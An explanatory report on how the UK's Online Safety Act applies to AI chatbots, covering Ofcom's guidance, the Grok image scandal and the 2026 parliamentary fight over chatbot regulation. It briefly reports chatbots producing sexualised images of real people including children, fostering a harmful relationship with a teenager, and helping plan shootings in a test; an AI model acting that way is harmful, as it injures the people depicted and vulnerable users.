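# The UK's illegal content duties for AI chatbots: how the law is being made and how Ofcom can enforce it

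## Why AI chatbots became a problem for the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires providers of certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content reaching their users, and of harmful content reaching children. It applies mainly to search engines and to services that carry other people's material, such as social networks. AI chatbots answer users' requests with text, images, audio or video from a generative model, so they fit the Act badly. It covers some of them but not others that pose much the same dangers. In February 2026, after people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, the government promised to put every chatbot provider under the Act's rules on illegal content. Keeping that promise requires new legislation, which is still being made.

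### What the Act requires

The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023 and has come into force in stages. Its illegal content duties have applied since March 2025, and its age-check rules for pornography since the end of July 2025. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act. It publishes codes of practice listing measures that providers can adopt to meet their duties, and it can investigate and fine providers that fall short. It can also ask a court to make other companies block a service in the UK. The duties concern a company's systems and processes, so Ofcom judges whether a provider manages risk properly, and one bad post is not enough to show a breach. For the same reason, Ofcom does not resolve individual users' complaints,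 though Woodhouse notes that it can use them to judge whether a service is doing enough.

Most of the duties fall on two kinds of service. User-to-user services, such as social networks, forums, message boards and dating apps, let one user encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. Search services, such as Google and Bing, let users search more than one website or database. Services that publish pornography have a separate duty to keep children out with highly effective age checks. The Act also applies to providers outside the UK if their services have links with the UK. In an answer to a parliamentary question, in Parallel Parliament's *Internet: Safety* (2025), a minister said that over 100,000 services were in scope, many of them with chatbots.

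Illegal content means content that amounts to an offence covered by the Act. The illegal content duties require providers to assess the risk of it appearing on their service, reduce that risk, deal with such content when they find it, and give users a way to report it and complain. The duties are strictest for the priority offences listed in the Act, which include terrorism, child sexual abuse, intimate image abuse and certain drugs, weapons and immigration offences. For these, providers must take proactive measures rather than wait for someone to report the material.

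A separate set of duties covers content that may be lawful but is harmful to children, such as posts that promote eating disorders. The two sets are easy to confuse in discussions of chatbots, because a conversation can harm a child without containing anything criminal. In February 2026, the government promised to extend the illegal content duties.

Some critics of the Act object that it threatens free expression, privacy and data security. Others think it is too weak on child protection generally and on AI in particular, and this second criticism grew stronger during 2025.

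### How a private answer fell outside the rules

The Act's definitions treat online services as carrying content that other people produce. One person posts something, another sees it, and the company has to manage the risk. Similarly, a search engine leads its user to pages that somebody else has published. With a generative model, the service itself produces the content, on request, for one person. Ofcom (2026) explained in a February statement that the duties on illegal content and children's safety cover AI-generated material only when users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results. A picture that a model makes for one user without searching the internet meets neither condition.

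The main case that the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties leave out is the standalone chatbot, meaning one that answers from its own model, does not search the live internet and does not let users share content with each other. Suppose a man gives an image generator of this kind a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without clothes. If he posts the result on a social network, the network has the same duties to its users over that picture as if he had made it by hand. If the picture stays in his private session, the company that runs the generator has no illegal content duty. Age-check rules still apply if a standalone chatbot can produce pornography. Ofcom has also pointed out that a chatbot can be in scope of the Act while some of the content it generates is not.

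The usual explanation for the omission is timing. Hersey (2025), in *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers*, observed that the Act was drafted before chatbots were mainstream. Tamsin Blow, a lawyer quoted in CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025), likewise cited chatbots as an example of how hard it is for law to keep pace with technology. That history seems right, but it does not make the result any easier to defend, because whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how it is built and has little to do with how dangerous it is. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can come with different protections. The department adds that private conversations, which may go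 on for hours, are harder for parents to see into and for regulators to find.

### From the open letter to the Grok images

Ofcom first addressed the subject publicly on 8 November 2024, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024), a note written two weeks later by the law firm Gordons, describes the letter as Ofcom's first published guidance on how the Act applied to generative AI. Two incidents prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had then created "virtual clones" of real people, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

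In the letter, Ofcom set out which chatbots the Act covered and urged their providers to prepare, with a first risk assessment due by mid-March 2025. It also said that AI-generated material shared on a user-to-user service counts as user-generated content, wherever the user made it, so a deepfake (a synthetic image, video or recording of a real person) used for fraud is treated like any other fraudulent post. On this reading, a platform like the one with the clones was an ordinary user-to-user service, since some users made the chatbots and others could talk to them. Ofcom did not specify in the letter which chatbots the Act left out.

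A year later that had become the main question. Westminster Brief records that a minister told the Commons on 12 November 2025 that the technology secretary had commissioned work on possible gaps in the legislation. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee replied that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI. Hersey reported that on 3 December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a parliamentary committee that new legislation on chatbots might be needed. CMS quotes her as being "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with these tools.

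Ofcom then added to its guidance by explaining which chatbots the Act does not cover, before the scandal that made this gap widely known. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), dated 18 December, states that a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. It adds that any change to Ofcom's powers is a matter for the government and Parliament.

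Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was available as a standalone service and through an account on X, Musk's social network, where users could publicly ask it for pictures. Around the start of 2026, reports spread that people were using the account to undress real people in photographs, including children, and sharing the results. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January to ask how the images had spread on such a scale, and opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Ofcom said such images could amount to intimate image abuse or pornography, and those of children to child sexual abuse material, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026).

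Other countries reacted too. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* lists a formal notice to X from the Indian government, a criminal investigation in France, and blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and the UK's data protection regulator opened one on 3 February. *Starmer to extend online safety rules to AI chatbots after Grok scandal* (Booth, 2026) reports that X had stopped Grok from creating sexualised images of real people in the UK by mid-February.

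Kendall had meanwhile repeated that not all chatbots were covered. In a January statement quoted in SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, the technology secretary promised to close any gaps, by legislation if necessary. Ofcom's investigation concerned whether X, the social network, had done enough to limit the spread of the images and take them down. On 3 February, Ofcom acknowledged that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" on the standalone Grok service. It could still examine whether xAI complied with the age-check rules for pornography, but while age checks may keep children from seeing sexualised pictures, they don't protect the people depicted. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, remarked that it took more than a superficial grasp of the Act to see why Ofcom would pursue X and not xAI.

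Three days later, on 6 February 2026, a change in the criminal law addressed part of the problem by making it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one. Sharing such images was already a crime. The new offence applies to the individual who makes or requests the image, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explained. It did not require the company behind the image generator to prevent the offence.

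### The announcement of 16 February 2026

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, addressed the matter in a speech on 16 February 2026. In *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), released before the speech, the UK government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all AI chatbot providers abide by the illegal content duties or face the consequences of breaking the law. Booth reported that these could include very large fines or having a service blocked in the UK.

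According to the notes at the foot of the press release, the government was tabling an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to allow it to require chatbots outside the Act to protect their users from illegal content. This was more modest than Starmer's statement, "Today we are closing loopholes that put children at risk", because such an amendment puts no duty on any provider. It lets ministers create the duty later, after deciding which services it should cover and what they should have to do. Most of the work since February has been about those decisions.

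The government's commitment on chatbot providers was also limited to illegal content, although DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reported that providers would be responsible for preventing "illegal or harmful content". Harm to children that is not illegal fell under a separate part of the same announcement, a consultation on children's wellbeing online. The consultation would consider restricting children's use of chatbots, setting a minimum age for social media and limiting features such as infinite scrolling. Ministers planned to take separate powers for this work in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, and the work has followed its own timetable. According to Westminster Brief, Kendall told MPs on 1 July about a decision, announced in June, to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s.

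Child-safety groups welcomed the February announcement, with reservations. Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, expected safety improvements within months, including action against high-risk chatbots, but he called the package a "downpayment" and asked Starmer for a new Online Safety Act. The chatbot duties have taken longer than he expected. Parliament granted the power in April, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (the 2026 Act), but the consultation on how to use it did not open until December.

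In July, Kendall was still responsible for online safety at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By 8 September, responsibility had moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, whose secretary of state, Lisa Nandy, made that day's statement, recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). Ian Murray is the department's minister for online safety, and Andy Burnham is now prime minister.

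### How many people use chatbots

Ofcom published survey figures on 24 November 2026 in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). In the previous six months, 81% of children and 64% of adults had used a chatbot, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of the children who used them, 35% did so every day. The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Among the child users, 53% used chatbots for schoolwork, and 9% had used one for company or to have someone to talk to.

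Telecompaper applies the 81% figure to children aged 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age applies it to all internet users aged 8 to 17. Either way, chatbot use is common among British children. The figures are less useful for assessing the gap in the law, because they measure use rather than harm and include chatbots that search the web and so already fall under the Act. They can't be used to work out how many children talk to a chatbot whose provider has no illegal content duties.

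As of December 2026, ministers have the power to impose illegal content duties on AI chatbots under section 216A of the Online Safety Act, which the 2026 Act inserted. A consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December and closes on 26 January 2027. Ministers have not yet made the regulations, so standalone chatbots remain outside those duties.

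## Working out whether a chatbot is already covered

The Online Safety Act has no separate category for chatbots, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on the service the chatbot belongs to. A provider has to work out whether users of that service can encounter each other's content, whether it searches more than one website or database, and whether it publishes pornography. If any of these is true, the Act applies, as long as the service has links with the UK and is not exempt. A service with several of these features has the duties that go with each.

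Providers are responsible for working out whether their chatbot is covered, though Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* gives examples to help them. Law firms have summarised the position very differently. Wiggin's *Generative AI and chatbots*, a note on Ofcom's open letter of November 2024, found "no room for doubt" that chatbot tools were within the Act. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) concluded that many standalone chatbots fall outside it, which is closer to the truth. Smith (2026) reports in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that some of the Act's supporters accuse Ofcom of interpreting it too narrowly, while the Act's critics complain that its scope is unclear.

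### Can users encounter each other's content?

Section 3 of the Online Safety Act 2023 defines a user-to-user service broadly. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows one user to encounter content shared by another, even if nobody uses the function or little of the service's content is shared this way. The Act's *Interpretation and final provisions* defines content as anything communicated over an internet service, publicly or privately, and encountering it as reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it.

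Ofcom applies this definition to platforms for user-made chatbots, and to services whose users can share a chatbot's text, images or videos with each other or talk to it together in a group chat.

Under the Online Safety Act, a company's own chatbot is not a user of its service, so a private conversation with it is not an exchange between two users. Section 55 treats a bot as a user only if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it. Without that rule, almost every chatbot would be a user-to-user service.

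The provider of a user-to-user service has the illegal content duties and, if children are likely to use the service, further duties on content harmful to them. Both sets of duties apply to user-generated content, which includes anything a user makes with software if another user may encounter it.

### Does it search more than one website or database?

A search service is an internet service that is, or includes, a search engine. A search engine need not cover the whole web, but it must search more than one website or database. A chatbot that searches the open web is therefore normally a search engine, but a shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own catalogue is not.

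In its 2024 letter, Ofcom put two kinds of generative AI tool in this category: those that modify or add to an existing search engine's results, and those that fetch live results from the internet on their own platform. Its example of the second kind was a tool that answers a health question with material from medical advice sites and patient forums.

The provider of a search service also has illegal content duties, but they apply to search content, which broadly means what users encounter in the search results or by clicking on them. Pages they reach by browsing further on a website do not count. Part 3 of the Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, also excludes paid advertisements and the websites of recognised news publishers.

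Under the Online Safety Act, a user-to-user service that includes a public search engine is a "combined service". Its provider must meet the Act's search duties for the search engine and the user-to-user duties for the rest of the service. Many of the best-known assistants could be combined services, since they can search the web and let people share conversations.

### Does it publish pornography?

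Part 5 of the Online Safety Act puts a duty on services that publish or display their own pornography. The Act defines pornography as content that someone could reasonably assume was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Part 5 expressly covers pornography that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user can see it and only for a moment. The drafters had evidently considered that a machine might make content for one person in private, but they provided for it only where the content was pornographic. This complicates the usual explanation that the Act was written too early to deal with chatbots.

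The provider can use age verification or age estimation to keep children out, but asking users to declare their own age does not count. The provider must also keep a written record of its methods and how it took users' privacy into account, and publish a summary. These rules have applied since 17 January 2025, some months before the matching rules for pornography that users share with each other.

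Part 5 exempts text-only content, even with emojis or a non-pornographic GIF attached. It therefore does not require age checks for a chatbot that engages in explicit sexual role-play only in writing, but it does if the chatbot also sends pornographic pictures or audio.

Ofcom's summary of the duty may be a little wider than the statute. Ofcom says a chatbot is regulated if it *can* generate pornographic material, whereas the Act refers to pornography that *is* published or displayed on the service. The difference hardly matters for Grok, because xAI's terms of service allow pornography. It could matter for an image generator whose provider has tried to block pornography but whose users occasionally get round the block.

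### Does it have links with the UK, and is it exempt?

A service has the required links with the UK if it has a significant number of UK users or if the UK is one of its target markets. People count as users whether or not they have registered. The Act sets no figure for "significant", but if a provider thinks it has too few UK users to meet this test, Ofcom expects it to be able to explain why. Evidence that the UK is a target market can come from how the provider designs and promotes the service and where its revenue comes from.

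Under a third test, a user-to-user or search service has UK links, even with a tiny audience, if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The harm must come from user-generated content or search content, so a dangerous private conversation would not be enough. Pornography services have no equivalent test, so a foreign image generator that has few UK users and does not target the UK market could escape the age-check duty.

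Several exemptions might apply to chatbots. One covers internal business services that only a closed group can use, such as staff intranets and collaboration tools. A company's staff-only assistant could therefore be exempt even if a public chatbot using the same model was not. Others cover certain services that public bodies provide, and services that UK schools and childcare providers offer for education or childcare. Another covers services whose users can communicate only by commenting on or rating the provider's own content. A website that published its own chatbot's answers and let visitors do nothing except rate them would seem to qualify.

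### Grok on X and Grok on its own

X is a user-to-user service, and its users could see the pictures that Grok posted there. Under the Act, only the entity that controls who can use such a service is its provider. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* therefore concerns the company that provides X, not the developer of the model.

How the Act classifies Grok's own posts is less clear. The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) argues that posts from an account controlled by the provider are not user-generated content, whether a person or a chatbot writes them. On that argument, Grok's replies would fall outside the duties if xAI runs the account on X's behalf. But a person who asked for a picture arguably generated it by using Grok as a tool, and anyone who reposted it certainly shared it. Ofcom did not choose between these arguments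 in its February statement.

If somebody made the same picture in the standalone Grok service and did not share it there, it was neither user-generated content nor search content, so xAI had no illegal content duty over it. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* went further, reporting that xAI's provision of Grok has no user-to-user or search element and so falls outside the Act altogether. Ofcom's statement about the standalone service was narrower, covering only the creation of illegal images "in this case". A service can be in scope even when some of its output is not, so standalone Grok could have a search feature, and even be a search service, without any duty applying to these pictures. The age-check rules for pornography could still apply to xAI.

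### An assistant that searches the live web

Winston Taylor thinks that a feature like ChatGPT's search function could make a service a search service. An assistant asked where to buy an illegal drug might search the web, list some sites, summarise them and add its own advice. If the assistant is a search service, the listed sites are easier to classify than the summary and the advice, because they look like ordinary search results.

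Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argues that the duties cover, at most, what the chatbot finds by searching. Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, doubts that they cover even that, because the Act defines search results as content presented in response to "a search request made by the user", and the chatbot does the searching on the user's behalf. Winston Taylor reads the definition more broadly, noting that it is not limited to copies of other people's material, so it could include a summary the chatbot has written itself.

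Rei-Anderson's more radical doubt is hard to accept when the user has clearly asked for something from the web, because the Act defines search as search by any means, including typed text and speech. The doubt is more persuasive when the user asks an ordinary question and the assistant runs a search without being asked to. Advice that the model adds from its training probably falls outside the duties unless it forms part of what the search engine presents.

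Whether an assistant is a search service may also depend on who controls the search engine it uses. Under section 229, a service does not "include" a search engine if the person who controls the engine does not control the rest of the service. An assistant that sends queries to another company's engine might therefore not be a search service, and Winston Taylor leaves the point open. The argument for including it seems stronger, because the Act describes the operations of a search engine as enabling users to make search requests and generating responses to them, and the assistant's provider can do both with an index that someone else built. Ofcom already treats DuckDuckGo and Ecosia as search services, although services of this kind buy their index from a larger company.

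### A platform for characters that users create

On Character.AI and similar platforms, people create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Ofcom, Winston Taylor and Rei-Anderson all accept that this can make the platform a user-to-user service. They disagree about how to treat what a character says in a private conversation.

In 2024 Ofcom said that any text, image or video from a user-made chatbot is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions this because user-generated content must be something that another user may encounter, and a reply in a private chat normally reaches only the person who prompted it. If Rei-Anderson is right, the platform has duties over the chatbot's public profile but not over its conversations, where most of the danger is.

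Ofcom's position still has a reasonable basis in the text. One user creates the character and another reads its replies, so if the creator generated those replies with an automated tool, another user has encountered them. The platform's own model composes every reply, though, perhaps long after the creator has stopped paying attention, so it is hard to say that the creator generated them. In February 2026, Ofcom wrote that the illegal content duties do not apply to one-to-one chats that involve no searching or sharing with other users. It did not say whether it still made an exception for characters created by users, which makes its view harder to follow.

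### A companion that only talks

A companion app with no search feature and no way to share characters or conversations is the clearest case of a chatbot outside the illegal content duties. Winston Taylor gives the example of Replika, whose users talk to an AI partner, and compares it to a game in which players never meet each other. Letting users personalise their companions doesn't bring the app under the duties if nobody else can use the result. The provider must check users' ages if the app generates sexual images, but the Act imposes no duty on it if the app only writes messages, even if a message encourages a user to commit suicide. GirlfriendGPT is similar but lets people share their characters, which, according to Winston Taylor, would seem to make the underlying platform a user-to-user service.

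### When one feature changes the answer

If the companion app adds a button for publishing a conversation in a public gallery, the whole service becomes user-to-user, even if nobody presses the button, and its provider must carry out an illegal content risk assessment. The button doesn't make private conversations more dangerous, and the new duties do little for the people in them, because those duties cover what other users may encounter. The provider can also avoid the duties by removing the button, which leaves the private conversations, the most worrying part of the service, unchanged.

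Shared links raise a similar problem. If anyone with a link can open a saved conversation, the service would seem to be user-to-user, since visitors can be users without registering. Winston Taylor reaches the same conclusion about the time Meta made users' conversations with its assistant public. The firm adds that it does not matter whether the user meant to share the conversation or whether anyone looked at it, though it leaves open which parts of a public conversation are regulated content. By contrast, when someone saves a picture from an image generator and posts it on a social network, only the network has duties. Two image generators can therefore have different legal positions because one offers a "copy link" button and the other only "save image", even if the same people see the pictures.

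Ofcom's guidance settles whether a group chat service is covered, but not whether every message in it is user-generated content. When four friends talk to an assistant together, their own messages are user-generated content. The assistant's replies are visible to all four, but they might not count as user-generated content under Winston Taylor's argument about provider-controlled accounts. Treating each reply as content from the friend who asked for it would avoid this result and fit Ofcom's approach to AI-generated material that users share. This works less well if the assistant replies unprompted.

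A service that includes a search engine is a search service however rarely the engine runs, so an assistant that searches for one question in a hundred is as much in scope as Google. But the duties apply to search content. If an assistant gave a user the same dangerous instructions twice, first from a website it had found by searching and then from its training, its provider might have a duty over the first answer alone. If the website belonged to a recognised news publisher, even that content would be excluded. The user may have no way of knowing which answer the law covers.

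## Choosing how to change the law

Parliament had three ways to regulate standalone chatbots in 2026. It could write duties for their providers into an Act, give ministers a power to write the duties later in regulations, or make it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot. The government chose the second option and added the power to the Crime and Policing Bill, a large criminal justice bill that had reached the House of Lords. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (non-party) peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed criminal offences in the same bill. The Lords accepted both the power and the offences in March, then dropped the offences in April and accepted a duty on ministers to report on their progress instead.

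### What each route had to offer

An Act of Parliament, or primary legislation, gets the closest scrutiny. Both Houses can amend any line of a bill before voting on the whole, so they can fix a bad definition or add a safeguard. The duties then stay the same until Parliament passes another Act, which gives companies some certainty and stops a later minister from quietly weakening them. Acts are usually criticised for taking too long, and in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Kidron mentions eight years of debate and two years of consultation behind the existing rules. Delay was less of a concern than usual in spring 2026, because a suitable bill was weeks from completion and duties added in March could have become law by the end of April, though ministers had not yet decided what the duties should be.

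Regulations, or secondary legislation, are quicker to make and change than an Act, and can hold technical detail that would make an Act unwieldy. Under the draft affirmative procedure, which applies to this power, both Houses must approve a draft but cannot amend it, so Parliament has much less influence over the wording. Providers also have no new duty until ministers use the power. Regulations can be enforced as effectively as an Act, since either can put chatbot providers under Ofcom's existing powers.

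A criminal offence can take effect without a code of practice from Ofcom. It can carry a prison sentence for individuals, which may worry executives more than a fine on their company, and it gives the police somebody to pursue. However, criminal law has to make clear who is liable and for what, and a prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecuting a company with no staff or assets in the UK is harder still.

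### The government's new clause

On 2 March 2026 the government published its new clause, Amendment 429B, which became section 216A of the Online Safety Act. The section allows the secretary of state to amend the Act by regulations to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from criminal use of AI services. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets a minister change an Act without a new Act.

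On the same day, the Lords rejected a narrower proposal for primary legislation by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Kidron's Amendment 209 would have added a section on assessing the risk that a service could generate child sexual abuse images. Kidron later said that the government's clause was broad enough to make this amendment unnecessary, but that officials meant to narrow the scope in the regulations. They could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

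Jonathan Hall KC, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined the clause the next day in *Round 2* (2026). He did not argue that such powers were necessarily wrong, given the pace of technological change, and he understood why ministers wanted to keep the Online Safety Act from becoming obsolete. But he was concerned that MPs who agreed with only half of the regulations would have to accept or reject them as a whole. MPs might also have too little time to work out the effects, and might have to rely on briefings from the government and lobby groups. Ofcom knows enough to provide an independent analysis, but Hall doubted that it would, because it seemed to see its job as applying rules, not arguing for new ones.

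Hall also pointed out that the power could, in principle, let ministers create new criminal offences, and suggested an amendment to rule this out. Section 216A in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains no such exclusion. The only provision it expressly stops ministers from changing is the Online Safety Act's section on the meaning of "harm".

### Baroness Kidron's offences

Kidron's alternative, published in full in a UK Parliament paper of 15 April, would have created two groups of offences. It defined an AI chatbot as a generative AI system designed to respond to commands in a way that mimics a human, or to hold conversations that mimic human ones.

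The first group covered chatbots that promoted terrorism or real-world violence, suggested tactics or targets for it, threatened national security, or encouraged activity that threatened public safety. The second covered illegal content as the Online Safety Act defines it. For users under 18, it also covered content harmful to children, chatbots likely to mislead a child into thinking they were human, and designs that coerced users into talking for longer. In both groups, it would have been a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to create or supply a chatbot that produced such content, to fail to assess the risk properly, or to fail to reduce it.

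The amendments set fairly detailed requirements for providers. Risk assessments had to include product testing and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). For companion chatbots, they also had to cover addictive design, sycophancy and emotional manipulation. A chatbot asked about health had to refer the user to the NHS website, and one asked about suicide had to refer them to the Samaritans or another qualified service. Providers also had to publish annual transparency reports.

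None of this was in the government's clause, so peers could learn what a chatbot company would have to do only from Kidron's version. But such detail goes out of date, and replacing the name of a helpline in an Act may take another Act. It also leaves room for mistakes. One line required the risk assessment for a companion chatbot to ensure that the chatbot used language "suggesting" that the relationship should be exclusive of others, presumably the opposite of what was intended. Parliament could have corrected the line before the bill passed, and Kidron had offered to work on the wording with ministers. Neither House could correct the same mistake in draft regulations, so ministers would have to withdraw the draft and lay a new one.

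A more serious difficulty was the scope of the main offence. It applied to a chatbot that "produces" prohibited content, and did not require the supplier to intend this or know about it. On a literal reading, one illegal answer among millions could have been enough. Any general-purpose chatbot with many users will probably give such an answer sooner or later, so most suppliers would have depended on the defences. One protected people who were testing a product for compliance. Another protected suppliers that had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report bad content, but a supplier would have had to prove this in a criminal court.

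Unlike the Online Safety Act and the government's clause, the amendments also gave individuals a right not to suffer serious harm from prohibited content made available through a chatbot. If a provider had infringed that right or was about to, a court could order it to act. Kidron complained that a family whose child had become entangled with a chatbot had nowhere to turn for help. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police have no perpetrator to look for because they do not treat a chatbot as a person.

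### The vote of 18 March

When the Lords debated the two schemes on 18 March, Kidron argued that the danger was too immediate for another consultation. Megan Garcia, whose son's death had helped prompt Ofcom's open letter in 2024, had come to Parliament on 5 March to speak about it. A few days before the debate, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had reported that eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help plan shootings in the US. Kidron said 45 expert organisations supported the amendments. The government's clause, by contrast, did not define a chatbot, did nothing about harm to children that was not illegal, and set no time limit.

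Other peers distrusted the use of regulations. Lord Russell of Liverpool, who had served on the committee that examines secondary legislation, called the quality of much of it "lamentable". He said that ministers often failed to explain what a set of regulations would do or to assess its impact, and that none of the previous year's regulations under the Online Safety Act had been particularly impressive. This last criticism is stronger evidence than a general dislike of Henry VIII powers, because it concerns recent regulations under the same Act.

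Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, supported Kidron and said the government's clause would be a "blank cheque" unless ministers gave several binding assurances. One was a procedure equivalent to the super-affirmative procedure, under which ministers publish a draft, consider what Parliament says about it, and can revise it before the final vote. That would have partly met Hall's objection, because Parliament could have influenced the wording without a formal right to amend it. He also wanted providers to be required to share technical information with Ofcom, and the regulations to remove any need to prove human intent behind what a chatbot generates.

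Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, opposed the government's clause and had doubts about Kidron's. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Davies asks whether the engineer who built a chatbot, the employee who released it, the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive would go to prison for its output, and whether Apple would be guilty of supplying the chatbot if its app store listed it. The version that reached the Commons partly addressed this, as it would have made a company's directors and managers liable along with the company if they had consented to the offence or connived at it. But the words "create, supply, or otherwise make available" could still have covered an engineer or an app store.

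Davies called the government's clause "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers" and warned that a future Reform UK government might use it to remove all regulation of AI. The second point is less convincing. Regulations under section 216A can narrow the rules by exempting particular AI services, but they must be for or connected with the purpose of reducing the risk of harm. A government that wanted to abolish the rules altogether would run less legal risk by passing a new Act.

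The government replied that it shared Kidron's aim but needed to consult before settling the details. The minister asked for "breathing space" to do so and reminded peers that they could reject the regulations. The need to consult was a fair reason to leave the content of the duties open, since it is hard to write good rules for services nobody has yet defined. It was a weaker reason for not setting a deadline, because ministers could have put one for the regulations in the clause and consulted in the meantime.

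Kidron told the House that it had to choose one scheme or the other, but it accepted both. Peers backed the offences against the government's wishes, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*. They also approved Amendment 429B by 83 votes to 64, with 81 of the 83 coming from Labour peers, according to UK Parliament's list. The bill completed its Lords stages on 25 March with 532 amendments, of which the government had opposed 27 (House of Commons Library, 2026), including the chatbot offences.

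### The Commons response and the second Lords vote

On 14 April the Commons rejected the chatbot offences. The minister Sarah Jones told MPs that regulation is "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for dealing with chatbots, according to an extract published by Parallel Parliament. In place of the offences, the Commons proposed Amendment 372A, which would require the secretary of state to report to Parliament by the end of the year on progress towards the regulations. Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026) reports that in the same debate MPs did back criminal liability for technology executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images shared without consent.

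The bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, and Kidron asked peers to insist on the offences. She said ministers had agreed to meet her only the night before, after tabling their own amendment. According to Hansard, she called a report on what the government had or had not done "process, not action". She also said the regulations would bring neither enforcement nor redress. She was right about redress, because section 216A does not mention any right for individuals to take a provider to court. But she overstated the problem with enforcement, because the section expressly allows regulations to extend Ofcom's enforcement powers, including fines, to AI services.

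In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill*, Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, set out the case against the offences more fully than the government had in March. He argued that they would duplicate the Online Safety Act, leave companies unsure how to comply and risk catching people who had acted in good faith. His main objection was that they would be much less effective than the Act against services based overseas, where he said some of the greatest risks lay.

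Kidron's amendments did try to deal with foreign services. If a provider committed one of the offences, Ofcom could have asked a court to restrict the chatbot in the UK, as it can under the Online Safety Act, and would have had to consider doing so quickly if lives were at risk. But this applied only if the provider already offered a service regulated by the Act and had committed the offence in connection with that service. It would not have covered a foreign company whose only product was an unregulated standalone chatbot, leaving British prosecutors or a private claimant to pursue the company. The government's argument was therefore strongest for the services that the existing law leaves out.

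Hanson also promised that, before laying draft regulations, ministers would share them with the relevant select committees in both Houses, opposition spokespeople and Kidron. This resembles the super-affirmative procedure that Clement-Jones had asked for, because people outside government can comment while ministers can still change the text. Unlike that procedure, the promise has no legal force, and the Act does not mention it.

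Kidron lost the vote by 115 to 121, so seven more supporters would have won it. Most of the drop in turnout since the previous division was among Conservatives. In that earlier division, on an unrelated amendment, 123 Conservative peers had voted and the government had lost by 186 to 144. Less than half an hour later, only 45 Conservatives voted, all of them for Kidron. Some may have gone home, but the party had allowed a free vote in March and its spokesman had never been convinced by the offences. Kidron kept the support of 37 Liberal Democrats and 23 crossbenchers, and two Labour peers voted with her against the government.

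That ended the dispute over chatbots, though the two Houses continued to exchange amendments on the bill until at least 23 April, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April. Section 248 of the 2026 Act, which contains the government's power, and section 249, which contains the duty to report, came into force that day.

### The progress report

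Section 249 requires the secretary of state to lay a report before Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards making the regulations, unless ministers lay a draft of the regulations before that date. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said on 8 December that it would consider the responses to its consultation and then lay regulations in 2027, so the report is still due. The government does not appear to have laid it yet.

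The duty is weak because ministers must report on their progress but aren't required to make any, and section 249 sets no deadline for the regulations. Parliament was stricter in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which it passed at about the same time. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, that Act required a progress report on age restrictions for online services before 29 July 2026, and regulations within 12 months of the report. A similar deadline in section 249 would have met one of Kidron's main objections and still left time to consult.

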